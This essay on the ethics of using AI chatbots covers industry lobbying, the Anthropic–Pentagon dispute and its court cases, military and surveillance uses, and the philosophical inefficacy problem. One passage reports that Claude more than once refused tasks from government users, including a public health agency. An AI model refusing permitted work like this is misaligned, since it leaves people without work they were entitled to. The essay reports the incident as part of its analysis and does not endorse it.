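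The industry is divided, though. The other network, Public First, has received money from Anthropic and favours regulation. The spending also seems to have achieved little in the general election. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed were defeated. Bores thinks the money spent on his race mainly drew attention to AI. It is harder to measure the effect on legislators who saw what happened to him and avoided such a campaign by not proposing a bill.

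Anthropic's support for regulation weakens the claim that every AI company buys influence to avoid it. Power is still a worry, because a company may support rules that benefit it, and most voters can't give millions to either side.

### Bowman's power argument

These facts are the raw material for the argument that Bowman keeps after rejecting the others. As he sets it out, it has four steps:

1. The AI industry is gathering power at other people's expense, above all by taking it from workers.
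2. It harms people in gathering this power and in using it.
3. People ought not to do things that give such an industry more power.
4. Using a model gives it more power, so people ought not to use one.

Bowman thinks the other popular objections make more sense as complaints about this power. A request for electricity harms nobody in itself, but a company that runs dirty generators or takes scarce water does so because local people can't stop it. Bad writing existed before AI, but the industry can now push its tools into web search, customer service and even decisions about whom to arrest or kill. Bowman blames job losses on employers and AI companies that want to replace workers' skill with machines they own, while other critics blame the models. He rejects the idea that AI gives everyone those skills, because the industry owns the useful models and people depend on it for access.

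This version improves on the separate complaints by explaining why they keep occurring together. A company in a hurry, with more money than the people it affects, is likely to take pirated books, hire moderators on week-long contracts and burn gas without a permit. Its weakness is that "power" is a broad term. There is strong evidence that AI companies try to influence elections, but little so far that they have taken power from workers, because the employment figures are mixed. Oil and drug companies have also tried to influence elections for decades, so the argument applies well beyond AI.

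Bowman accepts the first three steps and denies the fourth. He thinks the industry would be just as powerful if everyone stopped using its products, since investors and lenders fund it and many subscriptions probably lose money. In his view, people give it power by using the models uncritically, repeating its claims or helping to install its tools everywhere. He concludes that using the models is not necessarily wrong in itself, but that people have a duty to deny the industry power. He does this by mostly refusing to pay, teaching, arguing for restrictions at his university and obstructing the programs that collect training data.

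Bowman's financial claim was more plausible when he made it in March 2026 than it is now. Customers paid Anthropic $33.2 billion in the first nine months of the year, and the company made an operating profit of almost $1 billion in the second quarter. OpenAI fits his description better because it expects to use up $45 billion of cash this year. But investors care about its customers too, and shares in companies across the AI industry fell after reports that its revenue had stopped growing. A worldwide boycott would clearly take away much of the industry's power, though the effect of one cancelled subscription is a separate question. Bowman's distinction between critical and uncritical use still holds, but it no longer supports his claim that paying makes no difference to the industry.

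### Is the problem ownership?

Some people on the left share Bowman's dislike of the industry but think refusing its tools is the wrong response. In February 2026 the software developer Hong Minhee borrowed a point from Karl Marx in *Acting materialistically in an imperfect world*. Marx thought the English workers who smashed machines in the early nineteenth century had good reason to be angry, but that the trouble came from how owners used the machines, for example to lengthen the working day when they could have shortened it. Hong wants critics to ask who owns a model, whose labour keeps it going, who receives the surplus, and whether people can change those arrangements.

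Hong suggests several ways to change them, including licences that put conditions on training data, laws that force companies to release their models, and public bodies that build their own. None is a worked-out plan, and Hong admits relying too heavily on licences in an earlier essay. Which of them could succeed depends on unresolved political questions.

Hong also argues from personal experience. Hong's first language is Korean, and ordinary machine translation loses the finer points of an English essay. One critic of AI had set up his website to feed rubbish to the programs that gather text for language models, so Hong copied out the critic's essay by hand and gave it to a model to translate. Fluent English readers may see a chatbot as coming between them and an author, but for Hong it was the only way to follow the author's reasoning properly.

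This is a good reply to people who treat the technology itself as tainted, and Bowman would agree with much of it, because he also separates the models from the industry. But it doesn't show that using ChatGPT is acceptable before the ownership changes, since the fees go to the present owners, who can spend them on resisting the change. Hong's position fits best with using open-weight models, or with using a hosted model while campaigning for public ones. Changing the ownership also wouldn't settle every complaint, since a government could train a model on a novelist's work without asking as easily as a company could.

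If Anthropic's share sale spread ownership among millions of savers, they would share the profits, but the founders' single share would still outvote them all. Changing who holds power therefore requires changing the voting rules as well as the shareholders.

### Do users gain more than owners?

Defenders of the market point out that customers usually value a product at more than they pay for it. Somebody who would have paid $60 a month for a chatbot that costs $20 gains $40 a month, which doesn't appear in any company's accounts. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept about 2% of the value of their innovations since the Second World War, while consumers got nearly all the rest. If AI follows the same pattern, its owners may become extremely rich and still receive much less of its value than its users combined.

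The time workers report saving makes this plausible. Employed Americans say generative AI saves them, on average, 1.4 to 2.2% of their working hours, or about two and a half to four hours a month for someone who works full time. At $30 an hour, that time is worth $70 to $115, several times the price of a basic subscription. The average includes people who don't use AI, so those who do must save more.

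However, people who save time with AI may not keep the benefit. An employee who finishes early may get more work, and the Danish study that found no effect on chatbot users' pay suggests that the time they save doesn't raise their wages. These users may have an easier day, or their employers may take the benefit. Hong's translation is a clearer case of a gain that stays with the user.

Users may not keep as much of the benefit in future. Investors valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, about 22 times its annual revenue. That price makes sense only if they expect far larger profits, which would require many more customers, lower costs or higher prices. Users will do well as long as developers have to compete for them. If the leading developers get far ahead, through their chips or by using their models to build better ones, they could raise prices and take back much of the benefit users now get.

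Even if users gain more in total, that mostly addresses the complaint about wealth, not the one about power. A billion people who each gain $100 a year gain $100 billion in total, but they aren't going to pool it to influence an AI bill. A small group of companies and investors raised $180 million for a single set of elections.

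## How are frontier models used in war and surveillance, and what has that to do with ordinary users?

Armies, intelligence agencies and police forces also buy frontier models, so concerns about AI companies' power extend to how governments use the models. Much of what the public knows about military use comes from a 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The dispute reached two courts, whose records describe how the military used Claude and on what terms.

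### What Anthropic refused to allow

Anthropic was a willing military supplier. It says it has supported American forces since June 2024 and was the first frontier developer on the government's classified networks. Open Magazine's *The Claude War* reports that in November 2024 Anthropic formed a partnership with Amazon's cloud business and Palantir, which builds data systems for armies, spies and police. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

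*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of Anthropic's terms for military use. Military users had their own version of Claude, called Claude Gov, and by January 2026 their terms were looser than those for civilians. They could use it to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. But Anthropic banned its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for "lethal autonomous warfare", in which a weapon picks and attacks a target without a person making the decision.

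In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers never foresaw, so a promise to obey the law would not protect people enough. He objected to autonomous weapons on the grounds that Claude was not yet reliable enough. A better model would remove that objection, so Anthropic's position would not satisfy anyone who thinks it wrong in principle for a machine to decide to kill.

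The Pentagon argued that the government, not a supplier, decides how the country fights. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, also doubted that Anthropic would keep the model working in a crisis. He said its leaders had told him that the military would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to a limit. He was alarmed, too, that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's part in an operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record identify the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the raid of 3 January 2026 that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use of Claude.

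### The ban and the label

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Amodei three days to accept the clause. If Amodei refused, Hegseth said, he would either use emergency powers to make Anthropic supply Claude without limits or declare the company a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive military systems. Amodei replied on 26 February that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree.

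The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the military six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the label and told military contractors not to do business with the company. The formal letter that followed was narrower. Amodei (2026) said in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts.

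### What OpenAI signed

Hours after the ban, OpenAI agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as social credit scores. Yet the contract lets the Pentagon use the models "for all lawful purposes", which is essentially the wording that Anthropic rejected. The limits are in narrower clauses:

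- Weapons: the models "will not be used to independently direct autonomous weapons" whenever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".
- Surveillance, as first signed: they "shall not be used for unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information", as existing law defines this.
- Surveillance, as amended on 2 March: they "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals".

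The weapons clause forbids only what the law or the Pentagon's own policy already forbids. The policy it cites, Directive 3000.09, requires testing and human judgement over the use of force but does not ban autonomous weapons. OpenAI says the contract holds the Pentagon to the rules in force when OpenAI signed. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI replied that the Pentagon can change its policies at any time, and that the published wording doesn't hold it to the current version. He thought the surveillance laws did seem to bind the Pentagon, according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*.

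The first surveillance clause left a gap. An agency that needs a warrant to get records of someone's movements from a phone company can often buy similar records from a data broker. Katrina Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national security partnerships, said at first that OpenAI couldn't protect against an agency buying such data. The amendment closes much of the gap by ruling out "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, even with data the government has bought. OpenAI also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would need a separate agreement. But the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" may not cover an analysis that targets foreigners and also takes in data about Americans.

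Altman admitted that the first deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy" (Nolan, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*). The Intercept (2026) found that the company's changing explanations that week only raised more doubts about how far it would go along with the government.

OpenAI has a better argument about enforcement. It runs the models on cloud servers, filters the Pentagon's requests with its own software, and has staff with security clearance involved. Anthropic's two bans existed only in its contract. According to the court record, it had no technical means to enforce them and couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do. A filter might at least block a forbidden request, though critics doubt it will block much. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo, and Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, called the extra contract wording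 "window dressing".

OpenAI also claims that cloud-only use rules out fully autonomous weapons, which is too strong a claim. A drone that loses its connection cannot use the model, but a model in a data centre could still choose targets for a drone that stays connected.

### What the courts decided

Hegseth had invoked two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin paused the measures in March, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026) reports. On 27 August she ruled that the measures were "illegal and baseless" and that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing the company for criticising it.

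Lin also found no evidence that Anthropic could sabotage Claude. A model on a military system doesn't change, Anthropic can't access it, and the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. Government lawyers answered that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't inspect them like hardware, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). The worry is reasonable, but the government conceded that it applies equally to every other company's models.

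In April the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the label during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the label by two votes to one. The law, passed in 2018, covers the risk that anyone might "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work as the customer needs. The majority held that good motives make no difference, and that Anthropic shapes what Claude will do each time it trains a new version. The judges also noted that Claude had more than once refused tasks from government users, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. Lin had found that in one such incident, a public health agency was using the civilian version and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

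Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at deceit and sabotage, and that an openly stated limit is neither. She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Her warning carries weight because OpenAI kept more control over its models than Anthropic had. It can update the filters between the Pentagon and the model. If a supplier's power to restrict a model is a security risk, OpenAI's contract creates a bigger one, and the Pentagon accepted that contract on the day it banned Anthropic. The Pentagon could answer that OpenAI had at least agreed in principle to all lawful uses.

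In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request, saying the ruling will "threaten all defense contractors", according to Vincent (2026), in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*. The court had not decided by 20 November, though Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to agree to a rehearing. Meanwhile the label keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems.

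### What the models have done in combat

Maven is the Pentagon's software for finding and choosing targets. Palantir builds it, and it combines satellite pictures, drone video and intelligence reports on one map. A language model inside it can read the reports, answer an officer's questions in plain English and draft lists.

The United States attacked Iran on 28 February, the day after Trump's ban, while Claude was still being phased out. Claude was then the only AI system in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Decoder's *Anthropic officially deemed supply chain risk, CEO Amodei announces legal challenge*. The Washington Post, citing unnamed sources, reported that Maven, which had Claude built in, had suggested hundreds of targets in Iran, given their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The military confirmed only that it was using "advanced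 AI tools" in the war and said humans make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* (2026).

The military's use of AI in the war is established, but reports of Claude's exact part in choosing targets rely on anonymous accounts. Maven had other software for recognising objects long before it had Claude, and an outsider can't tell whether that software or Claude suggested a given target. What Claude did in the raid on Venezuela isn't public either.

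The assurance that "humans make the final decisions" is less comforting when few people do the checking. If a system proposes 500 targets and 20 officers have 12 hours to check them, each target gets about 29 minutes of one officer's time. With only two officers, each target gets less than three minutes. A person approves every strike in both cases, but in three minutes an officer has little chance of noticing that a family has moved into the building.

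Neither of Anthropic's bans covered this use. If a person approves a list that Claude drafted, the weapon isn't autonomous. Amodei said in February that Anthropic had never objected to any particular military operation. People who switched from ChatGPT to Claude that week because they opposed the war in Iran moved to a model that was reportedly being used in it.

### Surveillance, policing and private chats

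Governments have long held more data about people than their staff could read. An analyst might need a day to work out from location records and social media posts who one protester's friends are, while a model could do the same for thousands overnight. ACLU and CDT (2026), two American civil liberties groups, argued in a court brief supporting Anthropic that AI tools applied to such data can invade privacy, discourage free speech and make discriminatory profiling easier, and that existing law doesn't prevent this. They were warning about what the government could do, and their brief isn't evidence that the Pentagon has done it. OpenAI says the Pentagon told it that mass domestic surveillance is illegal and that none was planned.

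Police and immigration agencies also use language models, but the Pentagon's contracts don't bind them. OpenAI's contract refers to the Posse Comitatus Act, which limits soldiers' role in policing but doesn't apply to civilian agencies. The Department of Homeland Security's list of its AI systems includes a Palantir tool that uses commercial models to summarise and translate tips sent to ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. Axon, which makes police body cameras, sells software that uses an OpenAI model to draft police reports from the recordings. These are clerical tasks, but a bad summary can send officers to the wrong address.

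Much of the technology that critics of immigration raids object to, such as face recognition and number-plate readers, is unrelated to chatbots, so refusing to use ChatGPT is a poor way to oppose it.

Governments can also obtain users' conversations. In 2025 American investigators got a warrant for OpenAI's records on a ChatGPT user who had described his prompts to an undercover agent. OpenAI has said it may alert the police itself if a chat shows an imminent threat of serious violence to others. In February 2026 a federal judge in New York ruled that a defendant's exchanges with Claude were not confidential in the way that conversations with a lawyer are. Deleting a chat doesn't always erase it. For several months in 2025, the court hearing the newspapers' copyright case made OpenAI keep chats that users had deleted.

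Investigators can read emails in much the same way, but people may tell a chatbot things they would never put in an email. This is a risk to the user rather than a harm to others, so it is a reason to be careful about what to type. Running a model locally avoids most of the risk, although the police can still seize the computer.

### How the companies' policies compare

Google's policy has changed the most. In 2018 thousands of its employees protested against its work on Maven, then a project to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms. It dropped that promise in February 2025. By the end of August 2026 its Gemini model was available alongside ChatGPT and Grok on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal for its staff, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI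 portal* (Vincent, 2026).

| | Stated limits | How it enforces them | At the Pentagon, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No mass surveillance of Americans, no lethal autonomous warfare | Contract only | Excluded |
| OpenAI | Three red lines, but accepts "all lawful purposes" | Filters, cloud-only use, cleared staff and contract | Classified systems and GenAI.mil |
| Google | No general ban on weapons work since February 2025 | Little public detail | GenAI.mil |
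| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | No comparable red lines announced | Little public detail | Maven and GenAI.mil |

In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services, which leaves suppliers little room to set limits stricter than the law. He told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised the concerns it had, but some of their employees had raised them, and staff at OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

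Anthropic's and OpenAI's clauses limiting surveillance cover only Americans. A user in France or Brazil could pay for either company's model and get no protection from these clauses.

### What connects a civilian user to military use

Civilians pay for most of Anthropic's research, and the military benefits from it. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, about 0.15% of its annual revenue at the pace of the third quarter of 2026, so the company doesn't depend on military sales. At the rate Anthropic spent on future models in the first half of 2026, about $12 of a $20 subscription would go towards models that a government might later buy.

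An American taxpayer already supports the same armed forces far more directly. US defence spending is more than $850 billion a year, or about $2,500 per resident, compared with $240 for a year's chatbot subscription. An objector might treat taxes differently from subscriptions because taxes are compulsory. But the comparison suggests that giving up a chatbot does little to withdraw support from a war.

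Some critics make a stronger claim, that users' prompts improve the military's product. For that to be true:

1. The company has to train on the user's conversations.
2. The training has to make its next general model better.
3. The military has to use a version of that model.
4. The improvement has to help with military work.

OpenAI trains on chats from personal accounts unless the user switches this off, but by default it doesn't train on chats from business accounts. So the claim can be true of someone's free ChatGPT account but not of their work account.

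The military very likely uses versions of the civilian models. OpenAI says that it doesn't give the Pentagon models without safety training, and Michael says that Maven's users have tried newer versions of ChatGPT. Claude Gov must share most of its development with the civilian Claude, although the court record calls it a set of "dedicated models". Anthropic spends billions of dollars on computing for research, and wouldn't build an entirely separate frontier model for a customer paying at most $200 million over two years.

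It is harder to tell whether the improvement helps with military work. A model that learns from millions of chats to follow unclear instructions will also follow an officer's unclear instructions. But requests for recipes don't teach it to find missile launchers, and developers have many other sources of training data. The critics' claim is therefore probably true of users as a group, in a weak sense, but nobody has measured how much difference the chats make. Users who object can end this contribution by switching off training on their chats, and still use the model.

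Any training data shared between civilian and military use seems to go only to the military side, because Anthropic couldn't see what the military typed into Claude and so couldn't have trained the civilian version on those prompts.

A schoolteacher and a targeting officer may use versions of the same model. Civilians often share products or suppliers with armies. Airlines fly planes from Boeing, which also makes bombers, and hardly anyone thinks that a passenger takes part in an air raid. Language models differ in that the same general abilities serve both customers, so the teacher's model and the officer's improve together. Evidence about money and data can't settle whether benefiting from such a product can make someone complicit, because that depends on what counts as participation.

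### Is it wrong to sell AI to an army?

Anyone who isn't a pacifist thinks some wars of defence are justified and the soldiers who fight them should have good equipment. Better intelligence might also spare civilians, for example if a model finds an old report showing that a warehouse has become a clinic. OpenAI argues that the American military needs strong models because its potential adversaries are adopting AI too. These are good replies to someone who objects to all military contracts.

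It doesn't justify whatever the military then does. A critic who accepts that Ukraine may defend itself can still think the attack on Iran or the seizure of Maduro was wrong. A clause that allows "all lawful purposes" does little to reassure someone who thinks the government misreads the law. Critics make the strongest objection when they name the operation or kind of surveillance they oppose.

Defenders of military contracts also say that a company that refuses is soon replaced, and events mostly support them. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports Michael's statement that by September 2026 the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Claude, and that the work on Maven had moved months earlier. He added that Maven's users preferred ChatGPT and found Grok faster. *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has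 replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Palantir's technology chief saw no effect on operations. Both men have reasons to describe the change as painless, but nobody disputes that it happened. Google's withdrawal from Maven in 2018 didn't end that project either.

Anthropic's refusal probably improved OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, though it didn't keep AI out of the war in Iran. Customers and employees objected to OpenAI's deal, partly through the QuitGPT campaign, and within three days OpenAI had got the Pentagon to accept a ban on deliberately tracking Americans with purchased data. Anthropic had reportedly sought a similar guarantee before its own talks collapsed.

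That is the best argument for supporting a supplier that sets limits. If customers reward Anthropic for keeping limits that lost it a military contract, other developers learn that new business can make up for the loss. However, the limits were narrow, and Anthropic has kept working with the government. Lin's order cites news reports that the NSA began using Mythos, Anthropic's model with advanced hacking skills, in April 2026. A person who wants to avoid any connection with spying would not achieve that by choosing Claude.

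Altman was surprised that so many critics trusted unelected technology executives to decide how the government may use AI, when officials answer to Congress and ultimately to voters. This is a fair point against a company that tries to run military operations, and Anthropic's founders, who control most shareholder votes, aren't accountable to the public. But declining to supply a service is different from running military operations. The government could always buy from another company, as Lin pointed out, and it did so within months.

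## Does one person's use add to the harm?

OpenAI earns about $50 billion a year, so a customer who pays $240 a year for ChatGPT provides about five billionths of its revenue. If that customer cancelled, OpenAI would be very unlikely to build one fewer data centre or turn down a military contract. Philosophers call this the inefficacy problem. Many people together cause a serious harm, yet each of them can say, with some plausibility, that the harm would be just as bad without them. If the problem has no solution, arguments based on the difference one person makes give that person no reason to stop using AI, however badly the companies behave.

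### A Sunday drive and a thousand torturers

Most of the debate has been about climate change and meat. Sinnott-Armstrong (2005), in *It's Not My Fault*, imagines driving a petrol-hungry SUV for pleasure on a Sunday afternoon. He goes through the moral principles that might forbid the drive and finds none that he can defend. According to a set of lecture notes on the paper, he argues that the drive is neither necessary nor sufficient for global warming, because the warming would happen without it and the drive would cause none by itself. He still thinks it morally better not to drive like this, and allows that people who do it regularly should perhaps feel ashamed. But Freiman (2024) quotes him as saying that our real obligations are "to get governments to do their job".

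Vance (2025) compares one person's emissions to a drop of water from an eye-dropper falling into a flood. The flood is a metre deep, covers more than 40 times the area of Vatican City, and is already washing away homes. Vance thinks the drop most plausibly adds no harm.

*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) gives the classic case on the other side. A thousand torturers each have one victim. Each torturer turns a switch a thousand times, and the victim can't feel the difference that any single turn makes but ends up in severe pain. The torturers then change their method, so that each presses a button that turns the switch once on each of the thousand machines. The victims suffer exactly as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. If the drop in the flood is harmless because nobody could notice it, then none of these torturers does anything wrong, which is absurd.

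Parfit thought pain may be able to get worse by an amount too small to notice, so that each torturer adds a little to the pain of a thousand people and does as much harm as he used to do to one. Or perhaps no single torturer harms anyone, and each acts wrongly because he belongs to a group that together inflicts the pain. In 1984 Parfit relied on the second explanation because fewer people would dispute it. In a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), he took this back and argued that the effects of single acts are enough to explain why they are wrong. He also replaced the torturers, who are to blame for other reasons, with drivers in a city like Los Angeles who don't repair the purifiers on their exhausts. Chatbot users are more like those drivers, since hardly any of them want the harm.

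### A small chance of a large harm

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, points out that many cases that resemble the torturers example work differently. In his example, a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. Of every 25 customers, 24 therefore change nothing and one triggers the raising and killing of 25 more birds. A customer who doesn't know how many the butcher has sold has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 deaths, which is one death on average.

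More generally, if *n* purchases together cause harm *B* and give enjoyment *g*, each has an expected value of *g/n − B/n*. This is negative whenever the total harm exceeds the total enjoyment, however many purchases there are.

Parfit calls it a mistake to ignore a chance of one in several million when the stakes are high or when people take the chance many times. If nuclear engineers ignored every one-in-a-million risk that a component would fail on a given day, a world with many reactors and components would soon have a catastrophe.

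Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, replies that Kagan has the chance wrong. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month, always sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and sells the rest cheaply to a neighbour with a wood stove. If he ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. Kagan's reasoning gives each buyer a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing 5,000 extra shirts. But anyone who knows Richard's business knows that the 18,001st sale almost certainly won't happen, so buying a shirt has practically no effect on how many he prints. Budolfson thinks real supply chains are similar. Shops throw meat away or sell it to dog-food plants, and this slack absorbs one shopper's choice long before it affects a farm. The slack can be small, as long as it is reliable.

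Isaacs, Lerner and Russell (2022), in *Counting Your Chickens*, answer with market data. One estimate is that if Americans bought a million more chickens, farmers would raise only about 760,000 more, because the extra demand would raise the price and some other shoppers would buy less. Taken one at a time, those million purchases raise production by an average of about 0.76 chickens each. Some may have almost no effect, but then others must have more than the average, and a shopper with no inside knowledge has little reason to think that theirs is below it. Even for an imaginary restaurant chain that has ordered exactly a million chickens every month for ten years, they calculate an effect of more than 0.08 chickens for each one sold.

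Buffers can also weaken the case for collective action. *When is inefficacy objectionable?* (2020), a philosophy blog post, asks how many people would have to change their behaviour to get past the buffer. If no realistic number would be enough, the group has as little reason to act as the individual does.

Budolfson is right that Kagan's sum does not always hold. It works when people's uncertainty about total sales is large compared with the distance between thresholds, and it fails when they know that sales will stay far from any threshold. So the argument about AI depends on facts about AI companies.

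### Broome's expected harm and Nefsky's idea of helping

John Broome, in *A Reply To My Critics*, argues that thresholds don't matter for climate change because harm rises roughly in proportion to total emissions, so every tonne adds to it. Broome (2019), in *Against Denialism*, adds that a person's emissions may do harm and certainly do expected harm, which is the average of the possible harms weighted by their probability. One objection is that weather is chaotic, so a car trip might prevent a drought as easily as cause one. Chellappah, in *Collective Action & Climate Change*, replies that these unpredictable effects cancel out on average, but the warming does not.

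Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong (2018) consider the argument from expected value in *What's Wrong with Joyguzzling?* but still deny that anyone has a duty to give up a Sunday drive for pleasure. *Against Broome's "Against Denialism"* objects that Broome's argument proves too much and fits badly with his defence of carbon offsetting.

The argument need not prove too much, though, if expected harm gives only a pro tanto reason, one that other reasons can outweigh. If a tonne of CO2 does $200 of damage, the emissions from ten chatbot messages a day do about 14 cents of harm a year, and those from Hausfather's heavy use of agents do about $74. Almost any benefit outweighs the 14 cents. The $74 is enough harm that a user should be able to justify it, and many people who use agents that much could.

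Julia Nefsky doubts that expected value can fully explain why one person's use matters. *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) explains that, in the cases people care about, one person has either a tiny chance of making a difference or a chance of making only a tiny one. She argues instead that an act can help prevent a harm without determining whether it happens, provided the act isn't superfluous, meaning that the harm could still happen for lack of acts like it.

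In another of Parfit's examples, a thousand people each have a pint to pour into a cart that will go to wounded men in a desert, who will share the water equally. While the cart is filling, each pint helps to relieve the men's thirst, although no man could notice the extra drop. Once the cart is full, any further pint overflows and is wasted.

Walsh, in an essay on collective impact, accepts that individuals can contribute in this way but denies that they are therefore obliged to. Nefsky's idea is most useful for a boycott such as QuitGPT, which might fail because too few people join. It is less useful for judging how strong the reason to join is, and so whether that reason could outweigh what a user would lose by giving up the tool.

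### One request and the power grid

Budolfson gives the example of turning off the lights at home. He writes that this changes the voltage in the neighbourhood by too little for power producers to measure, so the expected effect on generation is essentially zero.

This is his least convincing case, because a power grid has no buffer like Richard's pile of unsold shirts. Grids store little electricity, so operators have to match generation to demand from second to second. When demand rises, the generators slow very slightly, and control systems raise their output until they are back at the right speed. The effect of one lamp is too small to detect in the readings, but generators still have to produce the energy it uses.

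A request to a chatbot therefore uses electricity at once, without a company having to make a decision first. The data centre does have one small threshold, like Kagan's crate of chickens, because chips work on many requests in a batch. A request that fills an empty place in a batch uses almost no extra electricity, while one that makes the company switch on another machine uses a lot. A company that handles billions of requests fills so many batches that the measured average is a fair estimate of what one request adds. The carbon is harder to estimate, since the extra power may come from turbines that would otherwise stand idle on a windy night, or from an old gas plant on a hot evening.

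### What a $240 subscription does

Subscription money affects emissions more slowly, by influencing companies' decisions to build. Suppose that a company opens another 100-megawatt data centre whenever its yearly revenue grows by $1 billion. These numbers are invented, but not wildly unrealistic. A $240 subscription then has about a 1 in 4.2 million chance of being the one that triggers a new centre. Running at full power on average American electricity, the centre would emit about 300,000 tonnes of CO2 a year. The subscription's expected emissions are therefore about 72 kg a year, as much as a 180-mile drive and roughly a hundred times what the light user's own messages emit.

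If Kagan's reasoning holds for AI companies, a subscriber may do more harm by paying the company than by using electricity. Budolfson's objection would apply if a company's revenue were stable and everyone knew it was far from the next threshold, but Anthropic's revenue rose from an annual rate of $10 billion at the start of 2026 to $68 billion by the third quarter, which would have carried it past dozens of thresholds like these.

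The same sum works for any harm. Call the harm a company does in a year *H*, and call *r* its responsiveness, meaning the percentage by which the harm falls when revenue falls by 1%. For a company with revenue of $50 billion:

expected harm of a subscription = ($240 ÷ $50 billion) × *r* × *H*

| Total harm in a year | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $4.80 | $0.48 | $0.05 |
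| $10 billion | $48 | $4.80 | $0.48 |
| $100 billion | $480 | $48 | $4.80 |

The five billionths has to be multiplied by a harm that may be very large, so the fraction alone doesn't show that the subscription does little harm. The harm exceeds the $240 price only if *r* × *H* is greater than the company's whole revenue. Someone who thinks a company does $10 billion of damage a year on $50 billion of sales would put the fee's harm at $48 at most, and can then ask whether the subscription is worth that much to them beyond its price. Many people will find it crude to put a price on deaths or lost privacy, but they can do the same arithmetic with deaths instead of dollars.

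Economists have measured *r* for chickens, but nobody has measured it for AI companies. It is probably low in the short run, because shortages of chips, turbines and grid connections limit how fast companies can build. If one customer leaves, another is likely to use the capacity. Anthropic's contracts also require it to pay Google and Amazon whether or not it needs the computing, which is a buffer of the kind Budolfson describes.

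Over five or ten years *r* should be higher, because companies sign such contracts when they expect revenue to grow. It also varies with the type of harm. The Pentagon replaced Claude within months, so even a large fall in one supplier's revenue would do little to stop the military using AI. A customer who switches from ChatGPT to Gemini moves $240 from one company to another, which helps only if the second company does less harm.

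Data has a weaker effect than money, for a reason Parfit gave in a 1988 draft. The marginal effect of an act equals the average when each act has the same effect however many people do it, but falls below the average when the effects shrink as the numbers grow. Training data is surely closer to the second case. A company with a billion users learns little from one more request for a soup recipe, so dividing the value of all the chats by the number of users would overstate what any one user contributes.

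The effect of a person's approval depends on who sees it. A retired man who asks a chatbot about his tomatoes influences almost nobody, while a manager who buys subscriptions for a department of 10,000 people spends $2.4 million a year and gives the tool official approval. Bowman thinks that withholding a few dollars a month has little direct effect, and expects refusing to matter more through the conversations it starts.

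### Do small savings add up?

Masley argues in *For the climate, little things don't add up* that tiny acts don't become important just because everyone does them. He imagines a man who stops his microwave one second early each time and boasts that if everyone copied him, the world would save more energy than he will use in his life. The man would be right, but the world would cut its emissions by the same trivial fraction as he cuts his own. Masley says that an activity that makes up 1/10,000 of a person's footprint will probably make up about 1/10,000 of humanity's.

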